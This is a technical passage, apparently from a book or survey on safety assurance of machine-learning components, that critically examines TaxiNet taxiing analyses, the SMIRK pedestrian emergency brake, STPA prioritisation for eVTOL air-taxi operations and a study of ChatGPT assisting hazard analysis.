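Bak and Tran could run the ACAS Xu networks on every rounded combination of five numbers, but nobody can do this for every photograph of a taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore took the camera and the network out of the analysis and put measured error rates in their place. They divided the taxiway into five bands and the heading into three ranges, and counted how often the network chose each one. For the heading, they found:

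| True heading | Network reports straight | Reports left | Reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network mistook the left of the centre line for the right in 8 of 11,108 images, so their claim that it does not make this error is nearly true of position. But it also estimated a left heading for 211 images in which the aircraft pointed right. If it places the aircraft on the centre line at the same time, the controller turns farther right.

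The rest of the model consists of simple rules. After each pair of estimates, the controller goes straight, turns left or turns right. A turn changes the heading by one range, and an aircraft that then points left or right moves one band in that direction. When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight, it goes straight in 61 percent of decisions, turns right in 27 percent and turns left in 12 percent. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all possible sequences of decisions that end with the aircraft off the taxiway or its heading beyond 35 degrees.

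The team then added a runtime guard. They extracted rules from neuron values in the network's last layers that indicate when an estimate is likely to be off by more than a metre or 5 degrees. If an image triggers one of these rules, the system takes another picture, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row. About 82 percent of the images passed. For these, the network chose the right heading range 76 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for all images, and the right band 66 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent.

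Păsăreanu and colleagues plotted the resulting probabilities as curves, which were lower with the guard. The values below follow from their published rules and error rates, assuming the system keeps taking pictures until one passes.

| Outcome | 3 decisions, no guard | 3 decisions, guard | 10 decisions, no guard | 10 decisions, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
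| Aircraft turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% | 9.6% | 4.5% |

The guard cuts the combined risk roughly in half, but the model aircraft's probability of leaving the taxiway still exceeds the limit of 0.001 within three decisions. The probability grows with every further decision, so a requirement that the aircraft shall "eventually" leave the taxiway with a probability of at most 0.001 cannot hold if the aircraft taxis for long enough. The requirement needs a time limit, such as the length of one taxi run.

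These percentages are useful for comparing designs, such as the system with and without the guard, but they don't forecast how a real aircraft would behave. In the model, a single wrong estimate can swing the heading by about 23 degrees and move the aircraft into the next band. A real aircraft takes a second or more to move that far, and in that time the controller receives several new estimates. Agogino and colleagues compared two networks for a similar task. Both made noticeable errors, but they kept a simulated aircraft on course because the controller was robust.

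The error rates are uncertain as well. The team used another tool, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for the results, but FACT could not finish within two hours for more than three decisions. The intervals also leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never output "right" for any of the 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left. The true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the error can make the controller turn an aircraft that already points left even farther left.

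### Errors that last longer than one image

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. At five images a second, five wrong estimates in a row leave the aircraft without a correct one for a full second. If the network is wrong on 2 percent of images and the errors are independent, the probability that five given estimates are all wrong is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion. If the errors are fully correlated, so that one wrong estimate means the next four are wrong too, the probability is 2 percent. That is about six million times as high, although the network's accuracy on a test set would be the same.

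Real errors probably fall between these extremes, but there is good reason to expect them to persist. Agogino and colleagues tested a centre-line network and found that its performance dropped sharply after about two in the afternoon, because the developers had trained it only on images taken at nine in the morning. Shadows do not change between one image and the next, and neither does dirt on the lens. Covering a sensitive part of the image was enough to make the simulated aircraft leave the runway.

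A difference in error rates between conditions can make consecutive errors much more likely. Suppose a network is wrong about 1 percent of images for most of the day and 21 percent in the late afternoon, which accounts for 5 percent of its images. Its average error rate is still 2 percent. But even if errors are independent within each period, the probability of five wrong images in a row is about 2 in 100,000, more than 6,000 times what it would be if every image had an independent 2 percent chance of error.

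The guard has the same weakness. If each image independently has an 18 percent chance of failing its check, three failures in a row occur about 0.6 percent of the time, so Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the system rarely has to stop. In low sun, however, a second picture of the same shadows may well fail for the same reason as the first, and the system would then stop far more often than the model predicts. If the guard does not detect the problem, taking more pictures does not help.

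The team states these assumptions and leaves relaxing them to future work. The engineers could improve the analysis by measuring separate error rates for morning, afternoon, rain and a dirty lens, and by keeping the condition constant during each simulated run. They could then report the probability for the worst condition instead of an average.

### What the network must get right

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analyse safety without using error rates. They model the controller and the aircraft and check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. They then allow the network to output any estimate. A program works backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to one, and rules these out. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption,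 which is the least that must be true of the network for the aircraft to stay safe.

The simplest version divides the taxiway into three bands and the heading into three ranges, so the network can give nine estimates. The program derives which estimates are acceptable in each of the seven states the model aircraft can reach.

| True state of the aircraft | What the controller may do | Acceptable estimates |
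|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | Anything | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, pointing left or right | Anything except turn farther that way | 6 of 9 |
| Left or right band, pointing straight | Anything except turn towards the edge | 6 of 9 |
| Right band pointing right, or left band pointing left | Only turn back | 3 of 9 |

The team translated the result back into metres and degrees for an aircraft that is in the right band and points right. Its true position is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right, and its true heading is more than 11.66 degrees to the right. The network may report the centre band if it reports the heading correctly, or a straight heading if it reports the band correctly. In each case the controller turns left, as it must.

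This is a far better requirement than "the output should not fluctuate". It follows from the two limits on the aircraft, and developers can check it on single labelled images. It also allows harmless errors. A perfect network would give only one of the nine estimates in each of the seven states, making 7 pairs of state and estimate, while the derived requirements accept 39. These requirements do not depend on how often errors occur or how long they last. According to the team, its industrial partner already uses them to help work out requirements for the network.

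The derived requirements also show where accuracy matters most. In the five-band model, an aircraft that is in the outermost right band and pointing right must turn left immediately. The measured error rates imply that it does so in only 80 percent of decisions, or 88 percent with the guard. Adding training images of aircraft near the edge could therefore help more than raising average accuracy. The team observed that the network performs best on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from there.

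The team also turned the assumption into a runtime monitor. Because the aircraft does not know its true position, the monitor uses only the network's sequence of estimates. Even with 101 bands on the taxiway, the monitor has only 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and aircraft. It took 82 seconds to generate.

The guarantee depends on how the monitor works, which is in effect by dead reckoning. It calculates where the aircraft must be from the turns it has made. In the model, the aircraft starts on the centre line and moves exactly as commanded, so the estimates determine the commands and therefore its position. If the camera freezes and the network keeps reporting "centre, straight", the monitor accepts every estimate, because an aircraft that started straight and never turned should still be on the line. A real aircraft whose heading is half a degree off would be 1.7 metres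 from the line after 200 metres and off the taxiway after about 900 metres.

The team mentions that another sensor could sometimes supply the true position. The monitor could then compare each estimate with the derived requirement for that position, and would detect the frozen camera before the aircraft reached the edge. The sensor would need to distinguish the bands reliably, even in conditions that cause camera errors.

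## An emergency brake that must recognise pedestrians

Păsăreanu and colleagues derived what TaxiNet must get right from two limits on the aircraft's position and heading. Engineers usually choose the error rates of a car's pedestrian detector less directly. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published every step of one such project, including the code, the images and the complete safety case.

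SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for country roads, and it exists only in a driving simulator. A radar on the simulated car detects an object and calculates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. If that time falls below four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. The network is YOLOv5s, a widely used object detector with about 7.5 million parameters. If it finds a pedestrian, software called the safety cage checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and whether the object obeys simple rules, such as staying on the ground. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

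### Harm without a fault

Drivers expect a car with automatic emergency braking to brake for people and not for shadows. It can get either wrong even when every part is working. ISO 26262, the established standard for road vehicles, covers faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. *PCICF* (2025), which proposes a way to classify pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from that standard in which detection software ignores a skateboarder because skateboarders move faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

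Under ISO 21448, engineers write requirements and analyse how the system could cause harm. Where the risk is unreasonable, they look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off the harmful behaviour. If the system's response to these is unacceptable, they change the system and start again. They then verify the system by testing it in scenarios they already know to be hazardous, and validate it by searching for hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of, adding any they find to the known ones. They stop when the remaining risk is small enough. The process covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

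SMIRK's operational design domain covers pedestrians moving at up to 15 km/h, and the fastest pedestrians in its images run at 14.4 km/h. A skateboarder moving at 20 km/h is outside the domain. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a manufacturer could not expect skateboarders to know about the limit.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a more serious gap in ISO 21448. For self-driving cars, the standard suggests breaking down an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance that engineers can verify for each component, but it is vague about how to do this. SMIRK only assists a driver, but its developers faced the same problem when deciding how often the detector may fail.

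ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies it to software that estimates a battery's charge, explains that engineers assign AI-related safety requirements to the AI system and develop that system in its own cycle, while ISO 26262 still governs the rest. A function with complex sensors, such as SMIRK, needs ISO 21448 as well. According to *PCICF*, ISO/PAS 8800 also covers whether training and test data are sufficient and diverse, for instance in people's size, age and pose. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 were still in preparation when Borg and colleagues did their work. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives their publication years as 2022 and 2024.

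### From two hazards to six numbers

The team's system safety requirement is that SMIRK shall start emergency braking "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The "if" rules out missed pedestrians, and the "only if" rules out ghost braking, where the car brakes for something that isn't a person. At a workshop, the team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, though the driver can still brake to prevent the collision. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

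A collision is "imminent" if it is less than four seconds away. The team took this figure from PeVi, an earlier system whose architecture SMIRK follows, and checked it against braking distances. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements below. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs only 24 metres to stop. Four seconds therefore leaves plenty of time to stop, but may be too early for emergency braking. A pedestrian walking towards the road at 1.5 metres per second is still six metres from the car's path four seconds before the collision, and may intend to wait at the edge. SMIRK would brake fully anyway, and this would count as a success in its tests.

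The table shows the six performance requirements for the detector and the results on the verification data.

| Requirement | What fixed the number | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | An example in the AMLAS guidance, checked in simulation | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | Earlier work by some of the same researchers | 0.18% | 3.2% |
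| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | The same earlier work | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| In 99% of sequences of five images, at most one miss within 80 m | A study of pedestrian detection at crossings | 99.87% | 97.7% |
| Position within 50 cm of the true one, within 80 m | The same study of crossings | Largest error 12.8 cm | Not reported separately |
| At least 10 images a second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the stopping distance | – | At least 19 a second |

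The last requirement has the clearest justification. At top speed the car travels 1.9 metres between images, so doubling the image rate would save at most about a metre.

None of the numbers comes from an acceptable accident rate. The 93 percent began as an illustration in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), who say that their examples only clarify the method and that the system's safety requirements should state what risk is acceptable. Borg and colleagues say they validated the figure for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests, but neither the analysis nor the tests show that missing seven people in a hundred is tolerable.

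Linking the limit on false detections to driving conditions would show how often it allows ghost braking. Suppose that once an hour the radar reports a harmless object on a collision course for one second, during which the detector checks ten images. If each image has a 0.1 percent chance of a false detection, the chance of ghost braking is about 1 percent. Someone who drives for an hour a day would experience it about once every three months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often another car is following closely, and SMIRK's domain contains no other cars.

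Engineers could also derive the permitted number of misses from the stopping distance. If a stationary person is in view from 78 metres, the detector can miss 27 images in a row and the car still stops in time. If the person only comes into view at 30 metres, it can miss only three. The sequence requirement comes closest to such a limit because it restricts misses that occur close together. It is also stricter than the 7 percent limit. If a detector missed 7 percent of images independently, about 4 percent of its five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, four times as many as the requirement allows.

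Four further requirements cover robustness. The detector must work in all situations within the domain and for pedestrians of any upright pose, size or appearance. The pose requirement does not cover people sitting or lying on the road. The domain is a single-lane rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, no traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed.

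### Six stages of evidence

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages, and each ends with a written argument that links the evidence to a claim. Together, the stages produce 34 documents, data sets and other artefacts.

| Stage | What engineers do | Main results for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | Two hazards to control: missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
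| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements and validate them | Six performance and four robustness requirements, and an inspection report |
| 3. Data | Specify relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data, and collect three separate sets | 20 data requirements, and images for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Train a model, test it and record the decisions | The trained network, a development log and internal test results |
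| 5. Verification | Test the model, or prove properties of it, independently of its developers | Results on 208,884 images, produced by engineers from another company |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model inside the complete system and record its expected errors | Results of 76 simulated scenarios and a log of known weaknesses |

During the second-stage inspection, reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements separately and then compared their findings. They noticed that nothing required the detector to work for people of every size and appearance, and the team added a requirement for each. But AMLAS takes the system-level requirements as given, so if four seconds is the wrong definition of "imminent", all six stages can still succeed without anyone noticing the error.

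In the third stage, the team generated images of eight simulated people, each walking or running through the same 616 scripted scenarios. The mix of men, women and children roughly follows deadly pedestrian accidents in Sweden, but with a higher share of women to reduce bias. Each person appears in only one of the three data sets. The training set contains two men and one woman, while the child and the road worker appear only in the verification data. This makes verification a better test of how the network handles unfamiliar people, but the training data doesn't have the same mix of people as the whole collection.

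The verification data is less demanding in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic conditions that could make the model fail, but SMIRK's verification images show different people in the same scripted scenarios, on the same road and in the same weather.

The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score. The developers set the threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections at 0.1 percent on their own images, but the rate was twice as high on the separate verification images. The team relied on the safety cage to correct this.

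### Road workers and the safety cage

The main part of the cage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small fraction of its size and then reconstructs it. It learned from the training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, the cage rejects the object and the car does not brake. The autoencoder could not reliably distinguish people from other objects at close range, so the team switched this check off below 10 metres.

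The cage rejected all the cubes and pyramids that represented harmless objects in the verification data. The remaining false detections were mostly distant children whom the detector had found but located imprecisely. A detection counts as correct only if the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap is at least half the area they cover together. A box of the right size fails this test if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width. Borg and colleagues point out that braking would still be right in such cases.

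But the cage also rejected people. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of images in which SMIRK missed the pedestrian.

| Pedestrian | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Male road worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Child within 80 m | Not reported | 0.6% |
| Anyone partly outside the image | 16% | 22% |

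Borg and colleagues examined the results for children in detail. Nearly all the misses were beyond 80 metres, where a child fills only a few pixels, so they concluded that the requirements held even for the most difficult group. They did not discuss the road worker. Adding the cage caused SMIRK to miss him in 2,600 images, up from 54, and all the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car. The data contain about 29,000 images of him within that distance, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 9 percent of them. This is above the 7 percent limit, although the average for all pedestrians, 3.2 percent, is well below it.

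The cage probably rejected the image because nobody in the training data wears work clothes. Its developers designed it to reject images unlike those it was trained on, but road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in the road.

A rejection is also worse than an ordinary miss because the cage ignores a rejected object from then on, whereas the detector can still find a missed person in the next image. The team chose this rule because its scenarios never contain more than one object. Rejecting a road worker in a single image can therefore prevent the car from braking at all.

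SMIRK also fails the requirement on sequences. The written requirement is that 99 percent of sequences contain at most one miss, but the team's results tables allow 3 percent to contain more. With the cage, 2.3 percent did, so the system passed the test despite failing the written requirement. If misses were independent, SMIRK's miss rate within 80 metres would have produced more than one miss in only about 0.4 percent of sequences. Instead the misses came in runs, as errors probably do on a taxiway, and the requirement was meant to limit such runs.

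The published accuracy figures are too low. The team divided the number of correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3 percent. SMIRK's detector alone found 99.9 percent of the pedestrians within 80 metres, and 98.0 percent remained after the safety cage filtered its output.

The final tests ran the whole system in simulation. SMIRK started braking immediately in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and did not brake for any of the 13 harmless objects, and the results were the same when the team varied speeds and distances by up to 10 percent. Two of the pedestrian scenarios ended in a collision but still passed, because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, a woman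 ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting her. A car that has about a second to brake should lose more speed than that, and the team doesn't explain why it didn't.

The team had selected the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, aiming to include every pair of values at least once. But six types of pedestrian and five walking directions make 30 pairs, too many for 25 scenarios to cover. The woman who ran at the car was the only pedestrian in the set who came straight towards it.

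### What a proof about pixels would cover

The York guidance allows formal verification in the fifth stage, but Borg and colleagues chose testing because they considered formal methods too immature for a network as complex as YOLOv5s. Image size is part of the difficulty, since each SMIRK image contains about 1.1 million colour values, compared with 3,072 in the photographs from VNN-COMP 2026.

Even with a faster solver, engineers would need a property to prove, and no known formula over pixel values defines a pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a learned component to do and the explicit requirements engineers can write for it. They doubt that anyone can write a credible, let alone complete, set of requirements for an open environment.

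This leaves local robustness, which engineers define around one image at a time. For SMIRK, it might read:

For every image in which no colour value differs by more than ε from this one, the detector shall report a box that overlaps the pedestrian's true box by at least half.

No choice of ε makes this a good substitute for recognising pedestrians. Suppose a woman's coat is 100 brightness steps darker than the grass behind her, on a scale of 0 to 255. If she takes one step to the side, some pixels change from coat to grass, so the new image is only covered if ε is at least 100. But an ε of 50 already allows the coat to become 50 steps lighter and the grass 50 steps darker, which makes them the same colour and hides her. Any ε large enough to cover her step therefore also requires the detector to find her when she is no longer visible. Hawkins and colleagues similarly argue that engineers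 learn little about how a network performs in rain by proving that it tolerates small changes to the pixels of one image.

Engineers can get closer to the real requirement by changing the image in physically meaningful ways. For example, they can blur part of it as dirt on the lens would, increase the blur step by step and record when the detector fails. Such tests don't prove that the detector meets the requirement. A solver can check a network together with an image generator, as in the VNN-COMP cases with road images, but the proof covers only the images the generator can produce.

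The rest of SMIRK is easier to verify than the detector. Engineers could prove that the car stops in time if the detector reports a pedestrian at 78 metres within 27 images, the cage accepts the report and the brakes slow the car at 8 metres per second squared. They would still be assuming that the detector reports the pedestrian in time, and would have to support that assumption with measured error rates, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft.

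### Whether test results can be enough

Relying on tests is easiest to justify when the domain is very small. The simulator's catalogue contains only eight suitable people, so the team could generate images of each at a range of speeds, angles and distances. The simulator records where the pedestrian is in every image, so nobody can label one wrongly. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on data that its developers had not used. Because the driver remains responsible for braking, the error limits are also high enough to check by testing, unlike the aviation limit of one in a billion. Borg and colleagues conclude that this evidence is sufficient for SMIRK in its domain, but state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

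This reasoning is sound for the simulated road, even though the results don't fully support the conclusion. The team could add road workers to the training data, correct the limit on sequences and repeat the tests in the same small simulated world.

The 208,884 images are much weaker evidence about performance on a real road than their number suggests. Neighbouring images are a tenth of a second apart and almost identical. The full set comes from 1,848 pedestrian scenarios and a few with cubes and pyramids, and shows only three different people. The complete system started braking in all 50 pedestrian scenarios, including the varied ones, but this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 percent at 95 percent confidence.

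Rare cases are a problem even with more data, because the requirements only limit average error rates. A detector that missed every wheelchair user could meet a 7 percent limit as long as wheelchair users appeared in fewer than 7 percent of the images. Narrowing the domain to upright pedestrians excludes such people from the statistics, but the car can still encounter them. If someone falls in front of the car, the situation is outside SMIRK's domain, but SMIRK cannot register this because it finds no pedestrian. The same could happen with a person pushing a bicycle, like the woman an Uber test car killed in 2018.

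Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulation adds its own gaps. Almost nothing varies in their images except the clouds. Nothing appears on the road unless someone put it there, so the detector has learned what isn't a pedestrian from empty scenes and a few cylinders. The tests for ghost braking use spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, which give little evidence of how SMIRK would respond to shadows, statues or people on posters. All pedestrians give the same radar signal. In earlier work, the team found that similar tests in two simulators could give considerably different results. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to identify such gaps and demonstrate that they don't matter for safety. Nobody has done this for SMIRK because it will only ever run in simulation.

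Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory, recommend recording objections like these, which they call defeaters, in the safety case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as the results for the road worker. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the use of cubes to represent everything that isn't a person. Engineers have to answer each defeater or accept less confidence in the claim. SMIRK's log of erroneous behaviour partly serves this purpose, but it lists only weaknesses the team noticed, and it omits the road worker.

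Another response is to keep measuring after the car is on the road. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a driverless car at a pedestrian crossing. The safety engineers want to monitor the probability that the car misses a pedestrian, but the car cannot measure this directly because it doesn't know which pedestrians it missed. The engineers responsible for the detector therefore propose substitutes, such as how much several networks disagree about the same image. They can also use the time of day, the weather and the car's speed, which affect how well perception works. Schubert and colleagues want developers to agree on these measurements early, because they determine which sensors and software interfaces the car needs.

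SMIRK's reconstruction error is a substitute of this kind, and the road worker example shows that how a system responds to a high error matters as much as the measurement. A high error means that the object is unfamiliar, but it could still be a person. SMIRK responds by leaving the braking to the driver. A driverless car has no driver to brake, so it would need to slow down for an unfamiliar object in its path until it had better evidence that it could ignore the object.

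## Air taxis and cars: ranking and drafting requirements with software

A single STPA can produce more unsafe control actions than a team has time to analyse. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had this problem while preparing for air taxis, small electric aircraft that take off vertically. The CAA's *STPA-based Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations* covers flights from a heliport in London to the aerodrome at Silverstone. Researchers at the University of Warwick did the analysis, and air traffic controllers, operators, pilots and CAA staff reviewed it.

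*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how the number of results grew and how the team reduced it. The aircraft has a pilot on board and no autonomous functions, and the team treated it as a black box. Engineers who replace the pilot with a learned component would face an even longer list of results.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions, from paperwork to landing | 317 |
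| Ranked as high priority and analysed for causes | 110 |
| Causes found | 377 |
| Requirements written in response | 432 |
| Requirements left after merging duplicates | 202 |
| Ranked as high priority | 124 |
| Not covered by existing regulations, policies or procedures | 56 |

The analysis was clearly useful, since 27 of the 56 gaps also affect helicopters that fly today. But the 110 actions led to about four requirements each, and at the same rate the other 207 would have added roughly 800 more. The team also modelled only the main organisations and the aircraft as a whole, and a more detailed diagram would have made every number larger.

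### Scoring a wrong clearance

*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team chose the 110. In one of the highest-ranked actions, air traffic control gives the air taxi an "onward clearance" with the wrong height or route when other aircraft are nearby. The analysts scored the first two factors below, and industry experts scored the other five.

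| Factor | Scale | Score for the wrong clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible loss | 1 to 20 | 20 (everyone dies) |
| Position of whoever gives the command | 1 (pilot) to 8 (regulator) | 7 (air traffic control) |
| Disruption to operations | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Criticality | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of noticing it in time | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Effect on other organisations | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Likelihood | 0 if regulations already address it, otherwise 1 | 1 |

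Multiplying the first two scores gives a severity score of 140 out of a possible 160. The team rescaled each expert score to run from 0 to 1 and added them up, which gives the wrong clearance 4.5 out of 5. A computer then changed every expert score at random by up to 10 percent, ranked all the actions again, and repeated this 1,000 times. The final expert score is the action's average rank plus a measure of how much the rank varied, so a low number means high priority. The wrong clearance scored 29.9. Finally, the team plotted severity against expert score on a five-by-five grid divided into five priority levels, and the wrong clearance fell in the highest level.

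The random changes were meant to deal with considerable disagreement between experts. Two experts, for example, ranked a missing instruction to hold outside a crowded area and a wrong weight calculation in opposite orders. But changing a score of 2 by up to 10 percent gives a value between 1.8 and 2.2, while an expert who disagreed would have given a 1 or a 3. The simulation therefore tests whether small arithmetic errors would change the ranking, but not whether a different expert's scores would. It also produced different results for the missing hold instruction and an inadequate request for pilot training, 29.87 and 29.77, although their expert scores were identical on all five factors.

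The team could have ranked the actions separately with each expert's scores and discussed the actions whose ranks differed most. The CAA mentions scoring in groups as an alternative. Elizebeth and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, that a single person sometimes reviewed the results on behalf of a whole organisation, and group scoring would have helped with this too.

### From the score to something engineers can check

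Because the wrong clearance ranked high, the team looked for its causes. One was that another aircraft had left its planned route without the controller or the air taxi's crew knowing. The team therefore required a mechanism that monitors aircraft and alerts controllers when position, altitude or speed is "not within the expected values". Experts compared the requirement with existing rules, found none that covered it, and recommended changing procedures.

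The decision for this action was therefore to change how air traffic control works. Nobody chose a verification method, and the requirement is not yet precise enough for one. Suppose an air taxi and a helicopter fly towards each other, each at 60 metres per second. If the controller needs 15 seconds to react to an alert and the pilots need another 10 to turn clear, the aircraft get 3 kilometres closer before they are clear. The alert has to come while they are still farther apart than that, and every 5 seconds of delay in the alert brings them another 600 metres closer.

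With such numbers, engineers could write that the system shall alert the controller within 5 seconds whenever an aircraft is more than 100 metres above or below its cleared height. They could prove that the alerting software does this for every sequence of radar readings, test the radar on recorded flights, and monitor the system in service for late alerts. If a neural network predicted the aircraft's path, they would also need the network's measured error rates.

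### Severe actions that rank low

The pilot has the lowest position score, 1, so even a pilot's mistake that kills everyone on board has a severity score of only 20 out of 160. The regulator's late approval of a flight, which causes part of the mission to be lost, scores 32. The experts put "aircraft control" given too late, when the air taxi is about to hit something, in their most urgent band, but on the severity axis it is in the lowest band, as is every other pilot action.

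El Badaoui and colleagues defend the position score by pointing out that a regulator's mistake can affect every operator and every pilot, but the experts had already scored the effect on other organisations, so the method counts it twice. El Badaoui and colleagues also concede that a single score for everything a controller does may misrepresent particular commands. The position score has a large effect on the results. The team gave high priority to 53 of the 124 unsafe control actions in the regulatory preparations, but to only 4 of the 34 in descent and landing. Those four produced just 5 of the 432 requirements.

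An action can also rank low because analysts linked it to the wrong loss. In one entry, passengers board without safety instructions and know little about the procedures. The analysts linked this only to customer satisfaction and business goals, so it scored 7 out of 20 and got the lowest priority, and the team never analysed its causes. Yet passengers who cannot find the exit may die if the battery catches fire after landing. The analysts did link another entry, about a pilot who doesn't explain where the emergency exits are, to loss of life.

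The ranking of requirements creates a further problem. In Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, 40 percent of a requirement's score depends on how thoroughly it removes the cause, 30 percent on whether regulations already cover it, and 15 percent each on time and cost. Cheap and quick requirements score higher. The team then multiplied the result by the priority of the unsafe control action behind the requirement. The published values for that priority fit a simple formula:

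severity score × (1 − expert score/100), or zero if the result is negative

Since the expert score is roughly a place in a ranking of 317, anything below about hundredth place gets a priority of zero, even if it could kill many people. The wrong clearance gets a priority of 98. The same clearance given too late gets 0, although its severity score is also 140. The requirement listed for the late clearance repeats existing regulations, so its low rank may be harmless. But another requirement with a priority of zero addresses an action by the regulator that has the maximum severity score of 160. No regulation covers that requirement, and the experts expected it to be cheap.

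The CAA plans to follow up lower-priority findings with the industry, so a low rank only delays them. But the method lets an expert's belief that something is unlikely reduce the chance that anyone checks, whereas aviation rules would require engineers to demonstrate that a catastrophic failure of the runway aid is rare. A safer rule would send every action that could kill someone to the next step and use the ranking only to decide the order. Engineers would then have to analyse many more causes, which is one reason they are interested in having software draft them.

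### ChatGPT and an emergency brake

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT on a car's automatic emergency brake and on software that balances electricity demand. They compared the unsafe control actions it identified with those in analyses that human experts had already published. For the command to brake, the experts listed four: no braking, inadequate braking when there is no risk of collision, braking too late, and braking for too long or too short a time.

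They tried three ways of working:

- The experts named the system and the method, and ChatGPT did the whole analysis in one go.
- The experts prompted it step by step, in five or six exchanges, without examining its answers.
- The experts examined and corrected each answer before they asked the next question.

When ChatGPT did the analysis in one go, it found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had found. Both step-by-step approaches found everything the experts had found and more, and the version with corrections found the most. Qi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is inadequate without human intervention, but that people working with it may do better than experts alone.

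The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the experts in the best version spent additional time on the analysis, and no comparison group spent the same time without ChatGPT. Experts taking a second look at a list of four entries would probably have added more anyway. The trial also stopped at unsafe control actions, so it provides no evidence about causes or requirements.

Its results on prompts are more informative. For 38 commands in the electricity system, the team compared a plain question, a question with general instructions, and a question that listed the parts of an unsafe control action. Experts counted an answer as wrong if it was false, illogical or unrelated to the question. The last, STPA-specific prompt raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points over the plain question and by 6 over the general instructions. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe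 control actions per command than the general instructions. Qi and colleagues describe its answers as more conservative. This is usually a bad trade for hazard analysis, because a reviewer can quickly delete a wrong entry but may not notice a missing one before an accident.

The team found that giving ChatGPT a more detailed diagram of the system had no significant effect. But the simplest group had only 5 commands, so the data are compatible with a difference of two unsafe control actions per command in either direction.

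Qi and colleagues used a single version of ChatGPT from 2023, and current models are far more capable, so the error rates are out of date. Using a better model would not show whether the gain came from the software or from the experts' extra time. A better model would also help least with new hazards. Qi and colleagues expect language models to help mainly with risks that are well documented somewhere but that a particular team overlooked. There is no record of how a newly trained network will behave in low sun until somebody tests it.

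### A model drafts and a verifier checks

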